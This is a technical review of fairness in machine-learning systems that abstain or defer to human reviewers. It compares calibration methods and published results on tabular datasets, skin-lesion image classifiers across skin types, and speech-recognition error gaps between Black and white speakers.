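Exact sufficiency is hard to achieve, and *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a weaker requirement for systems that predict a number. As the system abstains more, each group's average squared error must not rise on the cases it still predicts. The proposal responds to results like one on a dataset of annual medical costs, where predictions became more accurate for women, the majority, but less accurate for men as the system made fewer of them.

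An artificial example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, reproduces the effect. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus random noise. The variance of the noise is 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂ for the 90% majority and 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂) for the minority, so a higher x₂ means more uncertainty for the majority and less for the minority. A model without access to group membership learns the average of the two variances weighted by group size, which is 0.015 + 0.1x₁ + 0.12x₂.

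Two minority members might both have x₁ = 0.5. If one has x₂ = 0.1, the model estimates a variance of 0.077, but the true variance is 0.185. If the other has x₂ = 0.9, the model estimates 0.173, but the true variance is 0.065. A strict system therefore decides the unpredictable case and defers the predictable one. Shah and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty from x₁ alone. The error then falls for both groups as the system abstains more, but the overall error is slightly higher.

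Sufficiency provably guarantees this property. So does a weaker condition, which requires only that the outcome's average and variance, given the model's features, are the same in every group.

The criterion doesn't limit how unequal the gains are. It would allow an improvement like the one Jones and colleagues found on MultiNLI, where every group gained but the worst-served group fell further behind.

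A different baseline is the accuracy each group had before the system could abstain at all. Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, build a method called FAN around it. FAN starts from a finished classifier. On the training data, where the true answers are known, an optimizer chooses which cases to defer and which of the classifier's answers to reverse. It minimizes errors on the decided cases subject to three limits:

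- a chosen measure of disparity between groups must be at most ε;
- the deferral rate of each group must be at most δ, which can differ between groups;
- the error of each group on decided cases must be at most (1 + η) times its original error, where η is usually zero.

The optimizer needs the true answers, so it can't handle new cases. Yin and colleagues therefore train two neural networks to imitate its choices. The network that imitates the deferrals matched 80–96% of them on the training data, depending on the dataset and settings. Because the imitation is imperfect, a group's accuracy on new data sometimes drops slightly below its original level.

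Reversing some of the classifier's answers makes the limits easier to meet, but it leaves some people worse off. In one illustration, which ignores accuracy, a classifier accepts 30% of one group and 70% of another. The acceptance rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points, and the system may defer at most 10% of each group. Deferring 10% of the second group lowers its acceptance rate only to 60%, so the system also changes acceptances to rejections for another 20% of that group.

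The same kind of target can lead to more deferrals for the better-qualified group. Suppose the share of qualified people is 30 percentage points higher in one group, the classifier is wrong 10% of the time in both, and acceptance rates may differ by at most 5 points. Under Yin and colleagues' formula, the deferral limit must then be at least 5.6% for the better-qualified group but can be zero for the other. An added constraint can keep deferral rates similar across groups among people with the same true answer, but it increases overall error.

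This parity may not last, because Yin and colleagues count a deferred person as not accepted. If loan officers later approve the applicants the system deferred, the gap reopens.

"No harm" is also relative to the original classifier's performance. If that classifier was right about a group only 65% of the time, a system that stays at 65% does the group no harm by this definition, even if many of its members now also have to wait.

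### Criteria for prediction sets, and for the machine and the reviewer together

Equal set coverage protects against a rule that has 90% set coverage overall but concentrates all its misses on a small group. Tasar (2025), in *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*, credits the criterion to Romano and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020 to treat groups "with malice toward none." The usual method is to calibrate each group separately, using its own known cases to find its cut-off. This guarantees every group set coverage of at least 90%.

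Set coverage doesn't measure how long the lists are. Two groups can both have 90% coverage when one gets mostly single answers and the other gets mostly lists of every possible answer. Tasar reports that Cresswell and colleagues gave such lists to people in experiments, found that equal coverage increased disparities, and proposed equal set size instead.

Equal set size is meant to give every group equally specific answers. If a system defers to a person whenever a set contains more than one answer, and there are only two possible answers and no empty sets, the average set size is 1 plus the deferral rate, so equal set size means equal deferral. With three or more possible answers, two groups can have the same average set size but different deferral rates. For example, if every set in one group has two answers, while half the sets in another have one answer and half have three, the average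 is two in both groups, but the system defers everyone in the first group and only half of the second.

None of these criteria covers what the reviewer does. Madras and colleagues' learning to defer can include a fairness penalty on the errors of the whole system. For patients who really are ill, a group's joint miss rate is

(1 − d) × m + d × h,

where d is the share of them that the system defers, m is the model's miss rate on the rest, and h is the reviewers' miss rate on those they receive. The criterion asks for this rate to be equal across groups, and likewise for false alarms among healthy people.

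Requiring equal joint miss rates protects people from wrong outcomes whether the model or a reviewer makes the mistake, which is probably what most of them care about most. But it ignores how long deferred patients wait. If the model's miss rate m and the reviewers' miss rate h are both 8%, every group has a joint miss rate of 8%, even if the system defers 10% of one group's patients and 50% of another's. The equality also depends on who reviews the deferred cases. If new reviewers miss 20% in both groups, the joint rates become 9.2% and 14%.

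Reviewers can also be worse at judging one group. In a simulation by Tasar, they were right 85% of the time about one group and 95% about the other. Separate calibration sent them more cases from the group they judged less well, which made the gap in final accuracy up to 2.2 times as large.

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, point out that Madras and colleagues' method works through penalties, so nobody can fix the deferral rate in advance. Reviewers could end up with far more cases than they can handle.

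### Adjusting a finished classifier

Schreuder and Chzhen's method lets an institution choose each group's deferral rate. It also equalizes the share of "yes" answers among decided cases across groups, and it minimizes the error on decided cases under these two constraints.

The resulting rule has a simple form. For each group there is a band of scores that the system defers, with "yes" above it and "no" below. Suppose two groups have 100 loan applicants each. The estimated chances of repayment are spread evenly from 20% to 100% in the first group and from 0% to 80% in the second, and the lender wants to defer 20 people from each. The best rule then works out as follows:

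| | Refuse (40 people) | Defer (20 people) | Approve (40 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 20–52% | 52–68% | 68–100% |
| Second group | 0–32% | 32–48% | 48–80% |

An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying gets a refusal in the first group and a loan in the second. An applicant with a 60% chance has to wait for a loan officer only if they are in the first group.

To find the bands, Schreuder and Chzhen run the classifier on new cases from each group and add a little random noise to the scores to break ties. They then solve a linear program for two numbers per group, which set the position and width of that group's band. The new cases don't need known outcomes, because the deferral rate and the share of "yes" answers depend only on the scores. This makes it much easier to collect enough cases from a minority.

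It also means that the method can very nearly meet both constraints however bad the original classifier is. Meeting them is therefore not evidence of accuracy, which still depends on the quality of the scores. Schreuder and Chzhen mention that an institution could deliberately give a disadvantaged group more human review, but warn that the method assumes the reviewers are accurate and fair.

### Groups that overlap

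A Black woman in her sixties belongs to at least three groups. If each has its own threshold, it isn't clear which one applies to her. Giving every combination its own threshold leaves little data for each. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 calibration cases leave an average of 25 for each, while Tasar recommends at least 50 per group. Checking one attribute at a time isn't a good substitute, since Tasar found deferral gaps 10–29% larger for combinations such as sex and race than for single attributes.

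Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective omniprediction and fair abstention*, handle overlapping groups with a single rule. Their predictor is calibrated overall, and its errors average out to nearly zero within each group and within the parts of each group that a chosen family of simple rules can pick out. The system answers when the predicted probability is below ε or above 1 − ε, and abstains in between. They prove that the overall error is then small and that no group faces much more abstention than it would under the best error-free abstaining rule that the family can provide for that group.

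The guarantee is weaker for small groups because ε is a share of the whole population. For a group that makes up a fraction s of the population, the guaranteed minimum set coverage is 1 − ε/s, and abstention can exceed the group's best possible rate by as much as ε/s. With ε at 1%, a group that makes up 5% of the population is guaranteed set coverage of only 80% and may have up to 20 percentage points of avoidable abstention. The intersections that the method was designed to include are often about that small. The guarantee also doesn't ensure equal deferral rates, since the system may abstain often for a group if even the best rule for that group does.

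### Which methods need to know a person's group

Using any rule with a separate threshold, band or cut-off for each group requires knowing which group a new person belongs to. Separate calibration and Schreuder and Chzhen's method both have this requirement, and the law may restrict using group membership this way.

Lee and colleagues and Shah and colleagues use group labels only in training. A penalty like that of Madras and colleagues also needs the labels in training, but the trained rule doesn't have to take them as an input. FAN's networks take the classifier's score and a person's features, which may include or reveal the group. Casacuberta and Kanade define groups by features, so their predictor needs those features, although the same band applies to every score.

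### Why equal set coverage and equal deferral pull apart

With two possible answers, let p be the model's probability of "yes" and q the cut-off from calibration. In Tasar's version, the set includes "no" if p ≤ q and "yes" if p ≥ 1 − q. When q is above ½, the set holds both answers if p is between 1 − q and q, and one answer otherwise. The system defers when the set holds both, so q works like a confidence threshold.

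A set with two answers always contains the truth. A set with one answer misses it only if that answer is wrong, and this is a confident error. So for each group:

- set coverage = 1 − share of confident errors;
- share of confident errors = (1 − deferral rate) × (1 − selective accuracy).

Equal set coverage means that the same share of each group receives a confident error. Calibrating each group separately moves its cut-off until that share is about 10%, and the cut-off then determines how many two-answer sets the group receives.

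Suppose a shared cut-off defers 20 of 100 people in each of two groups. Of the 80 people it decides in each group, the model gets 4 wrong in the first and 16 in the second, so set coverage is 96% and 84%. To lower the first group to 90%, the system can decide some of the deferred cases until it has made six more errors, which might take 15 people. To raise the second group to 90%, it must defer more people until it has avoided six errors, which might take 20. Both groups then have 90% set coverage, but the system defers 5 people from the first and 40 from the second.

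The second equation implies that two groups that match on any two of set coverage, deferral rate and selective accuracy also match on the third, unless the system defers everybody. So two groups can have the same set coverage and deferral rate only if the model is equally accurate on the cases it decides in each group.

### The test on six datasets

Tasar measured the size of the conflict on six datasets common in fairness research, using five types of model, a target of 90% set coverage and 100 random seeds. The groups were men and women in four datasets, Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and customers under and over 40 in Bank Marketing. Each gap in the table is the absolute difference between the two groups, first with a shared cut-off and then with separate ones.

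| Dataset | What the model predicts | Difference in base rates | Coverage gap | Deferral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income | 0.198 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.051 → 0.129 |
| ACS Income | Income | 0.145 | 0.008 → 0.008 | 0.034 → 0.054 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 0.120 | 0.018 → 0.033 | 0.057 → 0.108 |
| German Credit | Credit risk | 0.102 | 0.035 → 0.057 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| Taiwan Credit | Default | 0.031 | 0.011 → 0.013 | 0.034 → 0.077 |
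| Bank Marketing | Subscription | 0.012 | 0.020 → 0.011 | 0.000 → 0.030 |

The results on the Adult dataset fit the derivation well. Separate cut-offs removed about three-quarters of the coverage gap but made the deferral gap two and a half times as large. The deferral gap also grew on the other five datasets.

The gain in coverage is much less consistent. The coverage gap shrank on only two datasets, stayed the same on one and grew on three. On those three (COMPAS, German Credit and Taiwan Credit), separate calibration made both gaps worse, so there was no trade-off. Tasar attributes this to separate calibration guaranteeing each group at least 90% coverage, since with few calibration cases one group can exceed that level by more than the other.

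Tasar's summary figures make the trade-off look better than these six rows do. In the preprint, separate calibration lowers the average coverage gap from 0.032 to 0.023, which Tasar reports as a 26% reduction, and raises the average deferral gap from 0.052 to 0.125. Averaged over the six rows, the coverage gap falls only from 0.024 to 0.022, or about 6%, and the deferral gap rises from 0.040 to 0.108, or 2.7 times.

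Some of the measured coverage gaps may be mostly noise. German Credit has only 200 test cases, and its coverage gap with a shared cut-off was 0.035. If the cases split 140 to 60 between the groups, random variation would produce an average gap of about 0.037 even if the true coverage were identical. With separate cut-offs, the system deferred 39.1% of one group and 14.4% of the other, a difference too large for random variation to explain.

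Tasar also tested cut-offs between fully shared and fully separate. The deferral gap grew steadily as the cut-offs moved apart, and no setting minimized both gaps. As a compromise, Tasar suggests moving a quarter to half of the way from shared to separate cut-offs. Average set coverage stayed within 0.3% of the target at every setting, but the formal guarantee holds only for fully shared or fully separate cut-offs.

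An auditor who compared only the model's error rates would see none of this. Separate calibration changes which cases go to a person but does not change the model's predictions, so the gaps in false positives and false negatives were identical under both methods.

### Do different base rates force the conflict?

Tasar also claims it is impossible to have both equal set coverage and equal deferral when base rates differ between groups. This is false as stated. The following counterexample has 1,000 people in each group and perfectly calibrated scores.

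| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Confident "no" | 600 people at 5% | 200 people at 10% |
| Uncertain | 200 people at 45% | 200 people at 55% |
| Confident "yes" | 200 people at 90% | 600 people at 95% |
| Truly positive | 300 (30%) | 700 (70%) |

The second group is the mirror image of the first. For a target of 90%, separate calibration gives both groups a cut-off of 0.55, so the 200 uncertain people in each get two-answer sets and go to review. Each group has 50 confident errors, 30 among the 600 people at one end of the score range and 20 among the 200 at the other. Deferral is 20% and set coverage is 95% in both groups, although the base rates are 30% and 70%. Uncertainty depends on how close scores are to the middle, and a group can have a low base rate without having more scores there.

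The preprint's abstract includes the qualifier "under specific conditions", and the proof relies on more than a difference in base rates. The prediction sets must come from a cut-off on a score that falls steadily as the model becomes more confident. The proof also makes an assumption about how the two groups' score densities compare. Tasar supports it by showing that the ratio of the densities ranged from 0.62 to 1.84 across the datasets, with a mean near 1. The mirror-image groups above break such a limit on the ratio, since nobody in the second group has a score of 5%.

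But a limit on the ratio wouldn't be enough. Suppose two groups have calibrated scores spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, with density 1 + 0.23(1 − 2p) in one and 1 − 0.23(1 − 2p) in the other. The ratio of the densities stays between 0.62 and 1.6, and the base rates are 46% and 54%. These groups are also mirror images, so their set coverage and deferral rates match at any shared cut-off.

In the outline of the proof, groups with "lower base rates or harder classification" need looser cut-offs to maintain coverage. Harder classification is enough to cause the conflict whatever the base rates are, and a lower base rate matters only if it comes with harder cases. If the system makes more confident errors on one group than on another at every deferral rate, it has to defer more of that group's members to bring both groups down to 10%.

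Tasar's own data also suggest that the difference in base rates is a poor guide to how severe the conflict will be, though six datasets are too few to settle the matter. ACS Income has the second-largest difference in base rates but the smallest increase in the deferral gap. The increase was larger in Bank Marketing, where the base rates are almost equal.

Separate calibration does not always widen the deferral gap either. Suppose a system serves only groups B and C from the earlier example, in equal numbers, and aims for 90% set coverage.

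| | Set coverage, B and C | Deferral rate, B and C | Cost to C if a wait costs 1 | Cost to C if a wait costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cut-off | 98.6% and 81.5% | 86.7% and 40.5% | 2.66 | 6.31 |
| Separate cut-offs | 90% and 90% | 51.1% and 63.1% | 2.26 | 7.94 |

Both gaps shrink here because the shared cut-off was deferring the wrong group. It sent most of B to review, while C mostly got automatic answers despite many confident errors. The change helps C if waits for review are short, but if they are long, C would have been better off with the automatic answers, even with those errors.

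## Tests on skin images

Tasar's six datasets hold records about people, such as income and credit history, and the models give a yes-or-no answer. Skin images are harder because a dermatology model may have to choose among more than a hundred conditions, and skin colour changes what the picture shows. Redness is a main sign of infection and burns, but on the darkest skin it often looks purple, brown or grey, according to *CAMEO* (2026), a study of AI diagnosis across skin tones.

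### Skin types judged by eye

Most of these tests sort people by Fitzpatrick type, a scale with six levels. Type I is very light skin that always burns and never tans, and type VI is deeply pigmented brown or black skin that never burns. The scale dates from 1975 and was originally a way to estimate how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, with no colour chart. Researchers now use it to measure skin colour, often by having someone look at a photograph and pick a level.

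People often pick different levels on a skin tone scale for the same person. Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, had three people rate photographs of the foreheads and cheeks of 90 hospital patients. Each rater was consistent from one viewing to the next, but the three pairs of raters scored only 0.63, 0.39 and 0.29 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They did no better with the Monk scale, a newer one with ten levels. Raters also tended to choose darker levels than patients who called themselves light, and lighter levels than patients who called themselves dark. Some of this is unavoidable, because a rater who disagrees with somebody at the end of the scale can only choose a level closer to the middle. The patients also rated themselves without a mirror, which may account for some of the difference.

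If raters put some dark-skinned patients in a middle group, a comparison between groups will probably understate the real difference. A system with a separate cut-off for each skin type will also apply the wrong cut-off to anyone whose recorded type is wrong.

Many public image collections have no skin-type labels, so some researchers estimate skin colour from the pixels. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) found that the fairness result for the same model changed with the estimate used. The number of skin-tone groups can also change the result. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), three models had accuracy gaps of 5.1 to 8.1 percentage points with three groups and 10.3 to 11.5 points with six. Even six groups can be too coarse. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through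 Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that people with less common skin tones risked lower accuracy even if they belonged to the largest group.

### How few images show dark skin

Only about 15% of the 92,092 images in Koole and colleagues' collection are labelled with a skin type, and those mostly show lighter skin. The researchers therefore reserved at least 100 test images for each type. The test set still had only six malignant lesions on type IV skin, so one more missed cancer would raise the miss rate for that type by 17 percentage points.

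Another widely used collection, Fitzpatrick17k, has 7.5 times as many images of type II skin as of type VI. *FairDisCo* (2022) nevertheless found that a model could be more accurate on type VI than on type II. The collection combines two dermatology atlases, and type VI had the highest accuracy of the six types on one and the fourth highest on the other. A skin type with few images therefore doesn't always have low accuracy. The mix of conditions probably matters too, since 83% of the type VI images show conditions that aren't growths, such as rashes, compared with 70% for type I.

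### Why an accuracy gap does not reveal a deferral gap

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) provides the best current estimate of the accuracy gap, pooling six studies that reported results by skin tone. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.89 for lighter skin (types I to III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV to VI). AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen malignant lesion than to a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Out of 100 such pairs, the models would put 11 in the wrong order on lighter skin and 18 on darker skin.

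This estimate relies partly on indirect evidence of skin type. Where a study gave no Fitzpatrick type, Tjiu and Lu accepted descriptions such as "African descent", and sometimes inferred skin type from the country. They treated Taiwan as roughly types III to IV, which fall on opposite sides of their dividing line. Where someone takes the picture seems to matter about as much as skin tone. The AUROC was 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 for smartphone images.

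AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within a group, while the deferral rate depends on how many scores fall in the uncertain band. If a model's scores for one group become more extreme but stay in the same order, the deferral rate can drop without any change in AUROC.

Suppose half the lesions in each group are malignant, and the system defers whenever its confidence is below 90%. Suppose also that the model's log-odds of malignancy, log(p/(1 − p)), follow a normal distribution for malignant lesions and its mirror image for harmless ones. The AUROC figures from Tjiu and Lu would then give the following results.

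| Group | AUROC | Deferred | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin, calibrated | 0.89 | 64% | 1.6% |
| Darker skin, calibrated | 0.82 | 84% | 1.0% |
| Darker skin, log-odds three times too large | 0.82 | 35% | 11.3% |

If the model is calibrated for both groups, patients with darker skin wait more often. If it is overconfident about darker skin, they wait less often but receive seven times as many confident errors as patients with lighter skin. The accuracy gap is the same in both cases. Either outcome could be serious. *CAMEO* reports that the median wait in Canada from a general practitioner's referral to treatment was 28.6 weeks in 2025.

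Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar deferral either. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, trained one classifier on images of mostly white patients and another on images of Asian patients. Their accuracies were 70.3% and 68.8%. With a target of 80% set coverage, most prediction sets for the first collection held one or two conditions, and most for the second held more than one. A system that deferred every patient whose set held more than one condition would therefore defer most of the Asian patients. The deferral rate for the mostly white collection would depend on how many sets held only one condition. The collections also differ in other ways, including the number of conditions (8 and 12), so even a clear difference in deferral would not show that ethnicity caused it.

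### An early test of separate calibration by skin type

In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) tested whether prediction sets can achieve equal coverage across skin types. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network, five times from different starting points on Fitzpatrick17k, a dataset of 16,577 images covering 114 conditions.

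Lu and colleagues built the prediction set for each new image in the usual way, adding conditions from most to least likely until their total probability reached a cut-off. They compared one shared cut-off with a separate cut-off for each skin type, and repeated the test for lower targets.

| Target set coverage | Coverage disparity, shared → separate | Set-size disparity, shared → separate |
|---|---|---|
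| 90% | 0.026 → 0.024 | 3.5 → 9.7 |
| 80% | 0.035 → 0.029 | 3.1 → 8.1 |
| 70% | 0.048 → 0.037 | 2.4 → 5.6 |
| 60% | 0.056 → 0.038 | 1.9 → 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.059 → 0.045 | 1.4 → 2.8 |

At the 90% target, separate calibration barely changed the coverage disparity but made the set-size disparity 2.8 times as large. The shared cut-off already covered the skin types almost equally, so there was little coverage disparity to reduce. Set sizes probably changed much more than coverage because the last conditions in a long set are unlikely ones, and adding several of them raises coverage only slightly.

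The disparities are smaller than they look. Lu and colleagues describe them as average differences between pairs of skin types, but their formula divides by the number of types instead of the number of pairs. With six types there are 15 pairs, so the formula gives 2.5 times the true average. If they calculated the figures this way, separate calibration raised the average difference in set size from 1.4 conditions to 3.9. The ratio between the two calibration methods is the same either way.

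With separate cut-offs, both the lightest and the darkest skin types had larger sets. Lu and colleagues suggest that this could be because lesions on lighter skin are more often malignant, and because type VI makes up only about 4% of the images. The explanation for lighter skin is not very convincing on its own, since malignant conditions make up 15.4% of the images for type I and 15.5% for type II, yet type I stood out and type II did not. The explanation for darker skin is more plausible, since 4% is about 660 images, or fewer than six per condition, and these have to cover training, calibration and testing.

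It's hard to say whether the larger sets are a burden. A doctor gets less help from a list of fifteen conditions than from a list of five. But if a clinic used the length of the list to choose cases for review, separate calibration would send more patients with type I or type VI skin to a doctor. This could benefit the type VI patients if the model is less reliable for them and the doctor does better than the model.

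After interviewing four clinicians, Lu and colleagues tested a more practical rule, which rules out cancer when none of the 11 malignant conditions is in the set. The share of harmless cases that the rule fails to clear resembles a deferral rate, but it excludes patients who have cancer. Shared and separate cut-offs performed similarly, with slight differences for skin types I and II. With larger sets, the rule generally catches more cancers but clears fewer harmless cases.

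### Narrowing the coverage gap without skin-type labels

A clinic may not know a patient's skin type, or may not want to use it. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, adjust the cut-off for each image without using skin type. They found that ordinary prediction sets tend to miss the true answer when the model is confident and wrong. To look for such cases, their method calculates a "trust score" by dividing the new image's distance from the nearest training image of a different condition by its distance from the nearest training image of the predicted condition. A low score suggests that the prediction is doubtful. The method sets the cut-off according to the trust score and the model's confidence.

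On Fitzpatrick17k, with a 90% target, they compared it with a shared cut-off and with separate calibration.

| Cut-off | Average distance from 90% coverage, across skin types | Coverage for the worst-served type | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.88 points | 86% | 27.3 |
| Separate for each skin type | 1.76 points | 86% | 27.5 |
| Based on confidence and trust score | 1.73 points | 87% | 30.2 |

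The method did at least as well as separate calibration, without using any skin-type labels. But it improved on a shared cut-off by only 0.15 points, about the size of the standard errors (0.13 to 0.18), so the improvement could be due to chance. It also added about three conditions to each set. Kaur and colleagues report only the average set size for all patients together, so it is unclear whether the extra conditions went mostly to patients with one skin type.

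In both experiments, a shared cut-off left only small coverage gaps between skin types on Fitzpatrick17k. That result may not hold in a clinic where few patients have dark skin.

### What good set coverage can hide

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of that risk. If 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black, coverage of the prediction sets could be 92% for white patients and only 62% for Black patients. Overall coverage would be 90.5%, which still meets the system's 90% target.

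Their experiments showed a similar problem between diagnoses rather than skin colours. On a collection of images with seven skin conditions, a shared cut-off met its overall coverage target only because it covered ordinary moles more often than necessary, while the other six conditions, including melanoma, fell below the target. The patients who most needed the guarantee were therefore less likely to get it. Checking coverage by skin type alone could miss this.

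Good coverage also says little about deferral. In an example from Mehrtens and colleagues with two possible answers, two very different systems have 90% set coverage:

- one defers 10% of patients, is right about 80% and is wrong about 10%;
- the other defers 90% of patients and is wrong about the remaining 10%.

With the seven conditions merged into two classes, harmless and malignant, most prediction sets contained both classes at high coverage targets. A clinic that deferred every patient with such a set would rarely use the model.

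Mehrtens and colleagues therefore advise against using set size to choose which cases a model should decide. They recommend setting a confidence threshold with a statistical test that guarantees a chosen selective accuracy, apart from a small, known chance of failure. That guarantee also holds only on average over all patients, so a hospital would still have to check it for each skin type.

They also question whether separate calibration is the best use of scarce images, since the same images could help train a better model. Training on all 660 images of type VI skin could reduce the errors, but it would leave none for calibration or for testing how many errors remain.

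### Fairness and deferral tested together

In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) tested deferral and fairness together on four collections of medical images. Their system, PecMan, trains a separate model for each group. For each new image, another network selects one or more of these models, a clinician, or both. PecMan needs group labels for training but not for new patients.

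Each method's score was its AUROC, reduced for differences between groups and averaged over every possible share of cases that the AI decides alone. Higher scores are better.

| Images | Groups | Simulated clinician's accuracy | Plain model | Best competing method | PecMan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Men and women | 98% | 90.5 | 95.6 | 97.2 |
| Mammograms (CMMD) | Up to 55 and over 55 | 92% and 98% | 84.2 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
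| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Men and women | 95% | 91.6 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | White and non-white | 95% | 90.3 | 91.0 | 92.2 |

PecMan had the best score on all four. It also beat a version of Madras and colleagues' learning-to-defer method that included a fairness penalty, which scored 93.6 on the skin images. Part of PecMan's advantage comes from combining clinicians' answers with the models' predictions, which improved accuracy even when a clinician looked at every case.

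We can learn less from the test about who bears the burden of deferral. It groups the skin images by sex, not skin type. The score measures the accuracy of the final answer but not waiting, so a method could score well while sending one group to clinicians far more often. The clinicians are also simulated, and for skin images they are right 98% of the time for both sexes and make mistakes at random. Real doctors find some cases harder than others, and may do worse on dark skin. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation doesn't fully reflect real clinical behaviour.

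### The missing deferral rates

No study of skin images appears to have published a deferral rate for each skin type, though several have published related measures. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a dermatology model, built at Google, that could abstain on conditions absent from its training data. The AUROC for separating these unfamiliar conditions from 26 common ones was 0.83 for skin types I and II, 0.84 for type III, 0.85 for type IV and 0.94 for types V and VI.

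The apparently strong result for the darkest skin rests on only 46 cases, 18 of them with unfamiliar conditions, and Guha Roy and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few. The proportion of unfamiliar conditions was similar in every group, between 38% and 41%, so a perfect system would have abstained about equally often for each. The actual system was imperfect, and its AUROC doesn't determine how often it would abstain, for the reason given earlier.

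Koole and colleagues measured uncertainty by skin type and also found that it can depend on the hospital. Images from one Australian hospital had the highest uncertainty of any source and the lowest accuracy. These images have a white background, while those from the other sources have a black one. When the researchers replaced the background with black in 16 of the hospital's images, uncertainty fell for all five methods they tested. A common threshold could therefore send this hospital's patients to review more often partly because of how the hospital takes photographs. If hospitals serve different populations, this kind of difference could look like an effect of skin colour.

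Deferral rates by skin type should be fairly easy to calculate, because researchers need only the model's confidence and the patient's skin type, not a diagnosis. With the 100 test images per type that Koole and colleagues reserved, an estimated deferral rate of 20% would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. That is imprecise, but enough to detect a large gap.

The figures would be useful to a hospital considering extra review for patients with darker skin, as in the NHS system DERM. The hospital would first need to know how often its existing threshold already sends these patients for review. It would have to measure this on its own patients rather than on images from an atlas, because the deferral rate depends on the mix of conditions. Finding out how many cancers the system confidently clears on dark skin is much harder, because it requires confirmed diagnoses for the patients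 whom no doctor reviewed, and enough cancers among them for a reliable count.

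## Tests on speech recognition

Mistakes in a transcript are easier to check than mistakes in diagnosing a mole, which can require a biopsy and a wait for the result. Anyone who understands the speaker can listen to the recording and write down what was said. Researchers have therefore measured accuracy for many groups of speakers and found that some systems add sentences nobody said, but they have hardly measured deferral.

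### From sound to words

A traditional speech recogniser combines two models. The acoustic model estimates which sounds a recording contains, and the language model estimates which words are likely to come next. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a language model that might assign "fence" a 5% chance after "the dog jumped over the". Newer systems merge the two steps. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that turn sound directly into letters, systems that learn likely wordings from transcribed recordings (680,000 hours of them for OpenAI's Whisper), and systems that pass the sound to a large language model already trained on text.

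The probability a speech recognizer assigns to each word can also serve as a confidence score. Deepgram, a transcription company, gives every word a score between 0 and 1 and states that about 93% of the words scored 0.93 are right. That figure covers all words together, so the scores could still be badly calibrated for some speakers.

Products respond to a low score in different ways. A transcription company can send the recording to a typist. A phone line may ask the caller to repeat a sentence and, after a few failures, transfer the call to an agent. *Design Considerations For Hypothesis Rejection Modules In Spoken Language Understanding Systems* (2022) describes a module for smart speakers that rejects doubtful interpretations of what the user wants. When a system asks for a repeat, it abstains without deferring, and the person speaking does the extra work.

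Rejecting a whole sentence also throws away the words the system got right. *RAS* (2026) therefore proposes that speech recognisers abstain only on the uncertain part of the sentence.

Researchers usually grade transcripts by word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

If someone says "please send the letter to my sister" and the system writes "please send a letter to sister now", it has substituted "a" for "the", deleted "my" and inserted "now". That is three errors for seven spoken words, an error rate of 43%. The rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts enough extra words.

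Nobody can work out a deferral rate from a word error rate, because an empty transcript and one in which every word is wrong both score 100%, even though only the empty one makes the failure obvious.

### Five commercial systems in 2020

Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 2,141 snippets from each group, matched on length and the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

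If a word error rate above 50% makes a transcript unusable, the transcripts were unusable for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and only 1.6% of the white speakers'. These figures can't be read as the share of callers who would end up with a human agent. A phone system has no correct transcript to compare with, so it can't calculate the word error rate, and it might give high confidence scores to many of the unusable transcripts.

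The gap was equally large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to the acoustic models. They also checked three publicly available language models, which on average predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers', though not for every feature of the dialect. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, had a perplexity (roughly, the number of plausible continuations) of 305 on "he a pastor", compared with 67 on "he's a pastor".

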